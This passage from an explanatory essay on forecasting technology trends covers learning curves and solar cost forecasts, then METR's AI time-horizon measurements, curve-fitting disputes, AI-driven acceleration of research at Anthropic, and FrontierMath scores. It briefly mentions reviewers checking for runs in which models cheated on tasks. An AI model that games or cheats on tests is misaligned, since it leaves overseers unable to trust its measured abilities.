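The choice also matters to anyone who wants to speed a technology up. A government can bring the price down by placing large orders if production makes things cheaper, but not if cost falls with time regardless. The correlation between production and cost doesn't show which is true, because people also buy more of a thing when its price drops. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation well established and the cause unproven. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War in which military demand did lower prices,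 but even there a plain trend over time predicted costs about as well as production did.

A Wright's law forecast also depends on how fast production grows, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the forecast. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) gives a central forecast that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. This assumes that the weight of cargo launched will keep growing by 13.3 per cent a year, which requires enough demand for launches. Launch costs have also fallen faster with each doubling of cumulative output since about 2010, so a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic.

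### Experts, models and the price of solar power

The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both methods on six energy technologies. They collected experts' forecasts from structured interviews and surveys, worked out what versions of Wright's and Moore's laws would have forecast at various past dates, and checked both sets of forecasts against costs in 2019.

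The models did better than the experts, as their 90 per cent likely ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre linked to one of the authors, adds that the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both experts and models tended to be too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the real cost for five of the six.

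This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no forecast looked more than ten years ahead and all six technologies belong to one industry. The same subsidies and climate policies pushed their costs down together, so the six results count for less than six independent ones would. The researchers also warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. The finding about narrow ranges has more support. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier reviews in which the true values fell outside experts' ranges too often.

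The largest errors came from official energy planning. Governments and the UN's climate panel rely on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), these models projected that the cost of solar power would fall by 2.6 per cent a year from 2010 to 2020, but it fell by about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, that took the cost to about 20 per cent of its starting level, rather than the projected 77 per cent.

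Many of these models projected that solar costs would level off because the modellers had set a floor, a minimum cost below which solar power could not fall. Actual costs fell below one floor after another. Including a floor is reasonable, since nothing becomes free, but modellers need a reason for its level. If costs fall below the floor and the modellers simply set a lower one, their reason for the first can't have been very good.

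Some official forecasts were too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. An analyst who had extended the cost records of solar and nuclear power would have forecast both more accurately.

The projections have improved, but many still put the cost of solar too high when compared with the forecasts of Baumgärtner and Farmer, who examined about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models. For solar, 85 per cent of the scenarios had higher costs in 2040 than their central forecast, and a few assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Most of the cost gap came from outdated starting prices. Once these were corrected, most scenarios agreed well with the forecast.

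Extrapolations of solar power have been wrong too. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth in solar output and found that it would supply a fifth of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with a favourable scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would generate 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. The agency's figure looks too low, but solar power will not supply a fifth of the world's energy in 2027 either. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that output strays from exponential growth more than cost does, and they gave no error range for their output projection. A share of the world's energy has to stop doubling as it nears 100 per cent, whereas a cost can keep halving without reaching zero.

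### Stalls and jumps

Solar power might give the impression that anyone who predicts a levelling-off is wrong. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) is a useful corrective. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, looked at 11 long records of performance and found 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. They include these:

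| Record | Year progress stopped | Length of plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 years |
| Tallest structure | 1963 | 46 years |
| Greatest altitude reached by people | 1970 | 53 years, and continuing in 2023 |
| Brightest artificial light | 1976 | 19 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 years |

Rapid progress can stop with little warning. Lasers raised the greatest light intensity people could produce by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then stayed the same for 19 years. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in 1976 would soon have been wrong by a factor of millions. The energy of particle accelerators kept rising, but much more slowly for about 20 years from 1960. AI Impacts counts that slowdown as a plateau.

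These figures give a crude base rate for stalls. The 11 records contain 18 stalls and 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, or about 460 years in total. That is about one stall per 25 years of progress. If that rate applied to a current trend, the trend would have about a one in three chance of stalling in the next ten years.

It probably overstates the danger for most technologies. AI Impacts judged the plateaus by eye, and it had first collected eight of the 11 records while looking for sudden jumps in progress, so those records may be more uneven than usual. Records also behave differently from costs, because a record stands until somebody builds a better machine, whereas a product's average price reflects every factory that makes it. People stopped setting altitude records after 1970 because governments stopped paying for flights to the Moon, not because of a physical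 limit.

AI Impacts lists several reasons other than a physical limit why progress may stop. Engineers may perfect one basic design and then have to wait for a new one. Cheap fuel may remove the reason to make tractors more efficient, or a war may pull researchers away. The curve looks much the same in every case, so predicting whether progress will resume requires knowing why it stopped.

A short pause is even weaker evidence that progress has stalled. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million listings of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1 per cent of a year's products reached, and counted a rise of at least 26 per cent as a substantial advance. Of 63 bursts of advance, 49 lasted a single year.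 In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79 per cent of the improvement on average.

The 79 per cent figure partly reflects how M'Hamdi and Jeong chose the periods, because a period that has to start with a big jump tends to have most of its progress at the start. The result for single-year bursts is more convincing, because their share stayed between 72 and 83 per cent as they varied the threshold from about 12 per cent to a doubling.

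M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the jumps in a larger set of 204 abilities. About 11 per cent of the abilities jumped in any one year. At that rate, an ability has about a 70 per cent chance of going three years without a jump, so three flat years are poor evidence of a plateau. They compared a simple model, based only on the past movements of the leading products, with one that added 20 facts about the market, including the number of new products and the competition between manufacturers. The extra facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. When the larger model put the chance of a jump at about 24 per cent, jumps happened 11 per cent of the time.

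Forecasters may be able to predict the average rate of progress over 20 years without being able to say in which years the progress will come. The exponential curves in this field look smooth partly because they average over many products and manufacturers.

### A floor with a reason behind it

Analysts can sometimes predict that a technology's cost will level off by splitting the cost into parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for solar and wind power, using about 20,000 figures from more than 60 countries. They divided the cost of building a plant into the main machine (the solar module or the wind turbine) and everything else, such as foundations, wiring, permits and labour. For solar, both parts have become about 12 per cent cheaper each year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, but the rest of a wind farm costs as much as it did almost three decades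 ago.

A total cost with one falling part and one fixed part can appear to fall exponentially for a long time. Suppose a turbine and the rest of the project each cost 50, and the turbine gets 4 per cent cheaper every year. The total falls by 2 per cent in the first year. After 30 years, the turbine costs 15 and the total is falling by less than 1 per cent a year. The total can't go below 50, because the rest of the project still costs that much.

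By this reasoning, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of electricity from wind to reach about $43 a megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually settle near $35. They think it will level off because turbines became cheaper largely by becoming bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers could get steadily better at the same job.

Farmer has spent years showing that forecasters were wrong to set a floor on the cost of solar power, and he now forecasts a floor for wind. The two positions are consistent because the wind floor is based on a measured cost that has not fallen. The forecast could still be wrong, since it extends a flat trend just as other forecasts extend a falling one, and a cheaper way to erect turbines would end that trend.

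### Survivors and prices

A technology gets into these databases only if people kept making it long enough to leave a record. Lafond and colleagues warn that their database probably has a strong bias, because most of its records come from earlier studies of falling costs. Farmer and Lafond also dropped the 13 products that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power. They judged improvement from each product's full record, which a forecaster partway through it could not have seen. Their results therefore apply to technologies that kept getting cheaper, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance that a given technology will.

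The data can't show how many new technologies get that far. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) gives a rough indication by following up the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005. Only one had passed $100 billion in sales, and three others had passed $10 billion. Several technologies the magazine had not picked did as well or better.

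Young technologies are also where extrapolation works worst, because *m* is small. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) looks at electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, and finds that the choice of model matters even when everyone agrees on how fast costs fall with experience. For example, an analyst has to decide whether experience in one country's factories lowers costs in another's, and reasonable answers lead to quite different prices. Most disputed path claims concern technologies at this stage or earlier. Fusion power, for instance, has no price, so it has no price trend to extend.

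The larger difficulty is that nearly all these records are of cost. Solar panels already turned sunlight into electricity in 1958, when one powered a satellite, and the change since then has been a fall in price. When price is the only obstacle, a price trend is the right evidence. But steam engines could have kept getting cheaper for another century without becoming light enough to fly, and Maxim could not have learned this from a chart of their price. Measures of ability, such as AI Impacts' records or the length of task that an AI model can complete, bear more directly on whether a technology will reach a goal. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested forecasts for 204 abilities, but only forecasts of whether a jump would come in a given year. Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts to test predictions of how far a cost would fall over as many as 20 years, and a claim that an ability is on a path to a goal needs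 a test of that kind.

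## Trends in AI: can the data show whether a curve will bend?

AI has a record of ability instead of a price record like that of solar modules. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, plots the length of the tasks that the best models can complete. Since 2019 the points have stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Many people who expect AGI soon begin by extending this line. Their critics reply that a logistic curve would have looked much the same up to now.

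### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

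METR gets from a pile of tasks to a trend in five steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs a model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
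4. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 per cent.
5. It plots the horizons of many models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms.

The curve in step 4 is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *β* sets how fast the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on METR's figures for it: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent, and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Together these imply a *β* of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 an 89 per cent chance on a ten-minute task and a 26 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three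 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The slope of the line in step 5 gives the doubling time. METR's original estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. So anyone who compares a horizon from the old suite with one from the new may mistake a change of tasks for progress.

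The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists several milestones. With METR's other measurements, the record runs like this:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (likely range 2 to 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
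| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (likely range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

(Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are from before that.)

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could have been a statistical accident. METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report that February, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

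The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the suite was still far from saturated at higher success rates. He meant this as a criticism, since 50 per cent is a low bar, but it also makes the 80 per cent horizon a better place to look for a bend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon at 42 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for Mythos Preview, less than half a year later. That is two and a half doublings, and well within the range the suite can measure. Two noisy points are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of slowing.

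### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on how long people took to complete the tasks, and these times are less certain than they appear on the chart. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers were few and unrepresentative. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such errors could change the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the testers were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

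The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to its better testers, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

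Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 took place on that flat stretch, and the later rise to 12 hours took place above it. If Fithian is right, METR's chart overstates the earlier progress relative to what followed, so correcting for the flat stretch would make recent progress look faster.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

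### Why early data can't separate the two curves

The percentage by which a logistic curve has fallen short of its initial exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached.

| Position, in initial doubling times | Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall |
|---|---|
| 5 before the inflection point | 3% |
| 4 before | 6% |
| 3 before | 11% |
| 2 before | 20% |
| 1 before | 33% |
| At the inflection point | 50% |
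| 1 after | 67% |
| 2 after | 80% |

With a doubling time of four months, the curve doesn't fall 10 per cent below the exponential until about a year before the inflection point, where it reaches half the exponential's value. GPT-5's likely range, from 117 to 480 minutes around a central estimate of 214, spans about a factor of two in each direction. So a measurement as uncertain as GPT-5's could come from a curve that is still exponential, or from one that has just reached its inflection point.

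The same rule shows why nobody can work out the ceiling from the chart. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, and we can tell only that this is less than 50 per cent below the exponential. The ceiling could then be anything above 32 hours. If we could tell that the horizon was less than 10 per cent below, the ceiling could still be anything above 160 hours. Both limits hold only if the forecaster knows the initial exponential exactly, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same few points.

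METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves. It says that when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It also says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler curve, but a logistic curve also shows almost no slowdown until it nears its inflection point.

A good fit doesn't help much either in showing whether a curve will bend. METR's original line had an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a straight line fitted to the logarithms of a noiseless logistic curve, over the 12 initial doubling times up to its inflection point, has an *R*² above 0.99. Nearly all of the variation comes from the early doublings, where the logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential.

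Testing more models helps, since the random errors in their results partly cancel. But every model takes the same tests, so any error in the tasks or the human times affects all the results.

### The sigmoid from Wharton

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the curve might already have bent. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

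Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scale on which each side measured error. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so it measures errors as ratios. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons directly and minimised the squared error in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes when it should be 4, and gives GPT-5 130 minutes when it should be 137. The errors are 4 and 7 minutes, so the squared error for GPT-5 is about three times that for GPT-4. In logarithms, the squared error for GPT-4 is about 175 times that for GPT-5.

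A fit in minutes therefore almost ignores the models from before 2024 and follows the shape of the last few points. METR's likely ranges favour a fit in logarithms, because they widen as the horizons grow, from a few hours across for GPT-5 to 61 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as expected if errors are proportional to the horizon. A fit in minutes would be right if the errors were about the same number of minutes for strong and weak models.

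Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes on the horizons, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair, since METR's curve wasn't designed to minimise errors in minutes. The comparison also tests both curves on the points they were fitted to.

A better test is to compare the sigmoid with later results. On the old suite, o3, released in April 2025, scored 92 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, scored 110. A sigmoid that passes close to both and reaches half its ceiling in June must have a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at about five hours, which is above that ceiling.

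Later models have to be compared on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon was 56 per cent longer on that suite than on the old one, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6's likely range starts at five hours, so that result alone doesn't quite rule out the curve. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least three times the ceiling, which is enough to rule it out.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a list of premature predictions that growth would level off, ahead of the official solar forecasts. He is right that the paper's curve levelled off too early. But Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their main claim was that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and one failed sigmoid doesn't refute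 it. Their later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is easier to criticise because its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, drops the original's question mark. Its abstract still repeats the disclaimer.

The paper also contains a more interesting model, which has had less attention. It splits ability into two parts that multiply each other:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability).

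Reasoning here means working through a problem in steps before answering, a skill OpenAI began to train for with o1. Each part follows its own logistic curve. When two parts are multiplied, their growth rates add. If each grows by 5 per cent a month, their product grows by about 10 per cent a month, and if one levels off, the product's growth drops to 5 per cent a month. A new part that arrives just as an old one slows down can therefore keep the product growing at a steady rate for years.

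Fitted to METR's data, this model puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Until about July 2026, its curve stays close to the exponential that Ge and colleagues took from METR, and then it levels off. Both the curve and the exponential were probably too low by spring 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives about eight hours by then, and Mythos Preview managed at least twice that.

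A model that assumes every part of a technology follows a logistic curve, and that no new part will arrive, produces a plateau whatever the data look like. Ge and colleagues admit that the plateau is "baked into" their model. They say the real question is whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that to specialists in the field.

### Four curves through the same points

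*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* approaches the problem more neutrally. The analysis treats METR's suite like a school exam and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. It then asks how ability has changed over time, and tries four shapes: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, two curves that can grow faster than that, and one that levels off. All four fit the existing data about equally well. They differ a great deal about when models will have even odds of completing a month's work, or 125 years' work:

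| Shape of the trend in ability | A month's work (95% interval) | 125 years' work (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

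The 125-year mark looks absurd, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used it as a threshold for an AI that could take over coding altogether. Three of the shapes differ by ten months on the nearer date and by two and a half years on the further one. The choice that matters most is whether there is a ceiling, and here the data offer no help. Each interval also assumes that its own curve is the right one, so none of them reflects the uncertainty about which to use. (They are too narrow for another reason as well, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.)

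Somebody from METR replied that data from older models, back to GPT-2, would rule out some of the curve shapes. The analyst added that data, but the four curves still fit almost equally well.

A second argument in the reanalysis was that METR's 80 per cent horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 97 per cent chance of completing an easy one-hour task, 80 per cent for a typical one and 35 per cent for a hard one. Its chance on a task picked at random from the three is only 71 per cent. METR's researchers answered that their simpler curve already accounts for most of this spread, since it is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, and the analyst withdrew the claim that METR had measured only the typical task.

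The two sides still had very different numbers for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 80 per cent horizon was 42 minutes, and the reanalysis gave about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the gap came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. He said people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and that where a task had both an estimate and a measured time, perhaps 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three.

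Even this large a disagreement about the level has a limited effect on the dates. Switching from the typical task to the random one delays the projected date for a month's work at 80 per cent reliability by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve. When something doubles every four months, a tenfold error in its level shifts the date by a little over a year.

### Does a trend last as long again as it has lasted?

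If the data can't show which curve is right, a forecaster might use a general rule about trends instead. Alexander suggests Lindy's law, under which we should expect something whose workings we don't understand to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two.

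The rule follows from one assumption: that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. If so, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a chance of

*s* ÷ (*T* + *s*)

of ending within the next *s* years. For *T* = 7 and *s* = 2 this is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The chance reaches one half when *s* equals *T*, so seven years is the median. (The average is infinite, because the formula allows for trends that go on almost for ever.)

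The result depends on when the trend began. Alexander says we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. By METR's figures, that was around 2024, when the doubling time fell from seven months to about four.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT model, as Alexander dates it (2017) | 9 years | 18% |
| First model on METR's chart (2019) | 7 years | 22% |
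| Speed-up in METR's data (2024) | 2 years | 50% |

AI Impacts' records of other technologies contain about one stall per 25 years of progress, which would put the chance of a stall at 8 per cent. So four defensible starting points give estimates from 8 to 50 per cent.

Fusion provides a small test of the rule. The triple product of tokamaks rose from 1969 to 1995 and then stopped rising. In 1976 the rule would have predicted an end in 1983, 12 years too early. In 1990 it would have predicted 2011, 16 years too late. For every trend that has ended, the rule's median prediction is too early during the first half of the trend's life and too late during the second, so it is right on average only when the moment of asking is random.

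People start arguing about a trend when it is making news, whereas the estimate from Lindy's law is based on asking at a random moment. A logistic curve gains the most per year at its inflection point. If the public gets interested then, the trend has less time left than Lindy's law suggests.

Lindy's law also doesn't predict which way a trend will change, and the one clear change in METR's data was a speed-up. The forecast depends heavily on which trend is assumed to last. Over seven more years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 33 years of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, and to almost 17,000 years if it doubled every four months. Lindy's law offers no way to choose between the two, and few people who accept the argument for the first would accept the second without asking what was driving the faster growth.

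Alexander offers Lindy's law only for cases of real ignorance. He would rather forecasters understood the process, as an engineer does when working out the top speed of a type of jet engine. He demands that anyone who predicts a bend either produce a model of AI progress or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That is reasonable, but it applies just as well to anyone who predicts that the trend will continue to some distant level.

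### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, instead combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index accounts for the estimated difficulty of each benchmark, so it can be used to compare models that were tested on different ones. Progress on this index looks like a straight line. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Jaeho Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

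Epoch's straight line and METR's exponential can both be right, because the index behaves like a logarithm. Earthquake magnitudes work in the same way, since a steady climb in magnitude means that the energy is multiplying. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months, which is also the doubling time that the Bayesian reanalysis found for the 50 per cent horizon.

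Whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on the units, but a change in its pace is a matter of fact and should show up in both measures. If horizons began to double every eight months instead of every four, Epoch's line would still be straight, but it would rise only half as fast. It is therefore a mistake to cite the straight line as evidence that AI isn't growing exponentially, or to cite the steepening of METR's curve on an ordinary scale as evidence of acceleration.

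The two measures can disagree because they test different things. Astra leads Epoch's general index, but on software engineering alone it scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so Claude Fable 5.1 might well rank above Astra there. The pattern of five points per doubling also comes only from models that METR has tested, and it could fail for models beyond the 16-hour limit, where nobody has been able to check it.

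### What could bend the curve

*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. Part of the rapid progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. At first this used little of their computing. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by shifting computing from other work. Once the share reaches half, shifting more can at most double it, and any further growth requires more computing in total. By November 2026, neither METR's new measurements nor OpenAI's showed a slowdown.

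Total computing is growing too, but its growth depends on money, chips and electricity. A hypothetical company that triples its computing every year would need 27 times as much after three years. Even if its chips did 40 per cent more work per unit of electricity each year, it would need about ten times the power. Alexander reports that forecasters who model the industry in detail think companies can keep expanding at the current rate for another few years by building data centres. After that, progress would slow unless better methods made up the difference.

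Data are harder to predict. Researchers have kept finding new ways to produce training material when old sources ran short, and Alexander says nobody knows how long they can continue. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can often do this in mathematics and coding, but judging a choice of research direction is much harder because it may take years to prove right or wrong. METR's November results fit that explanation, showing steady gains on checkable tasks and weaker results on those that need judgement. The curve could therefore bend for work that needs judgement but not for work a program can check.

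The main reason to expect the curve to bend upwards is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that, since October 2025, the company's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On such an index, 1.9 times the rate means horizons double in about half the time. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

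Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That seems hard to square with a company that is moving only twice as fast, but the two figures can both be true. If 55 per cent of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole job goes twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time at all, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast. Further acceleration then depends on whether AI can take over the remaining 45 per cent. (The reports of 12-fold gains come partly from informal polls on Slack, so they may simply be too high.)

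There are other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. Naam argues that much of it came from catching up with the leaders, which a company can do even if the leaders don't speed up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the change. This needn't contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without spending more on training runs.

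OpenAI's figures point to a smaller effect. On its own version of the index, OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than Epoch's figure of 14. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that over the same period, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent. If AI were already doubling the pace of research throughout the industry, the effect should have been clearer at OpenAI.

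Whether the acceleration will continue depends on bottlenecks. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says it saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It adds that its view changed several times as more detailed information came in, and that it isn't confident in its current view. Outsiders can't check that view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

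## Benchmarks, field experiments and systems in use

METR builds its chart from test results, and most other claims about how close AI is to a goal also depend on tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People use the scores mainly to judge an ability, such as mathematical research or legal work, and a test is valid if its scores are evidence about that ability.

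Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 53 per cent came with any evidence of validity, meaning evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a test that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to be easy to handle by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model copes with larger ones.

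### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch added Tier 4, the top level, in July 2025, and AI needed about 14 months to finish it:

| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 |
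|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |

OpenAI reported the last figure for its own model. Astra then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. According to AI World, the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that problems one tier down would remain too hard for AI for several years.

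OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which is an obvious reason to distrust its models' scores. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see (7 of 28) and 55 per cent of those it couldn't (11 of 20). The difference may be chance, but leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5 Pro had shown a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

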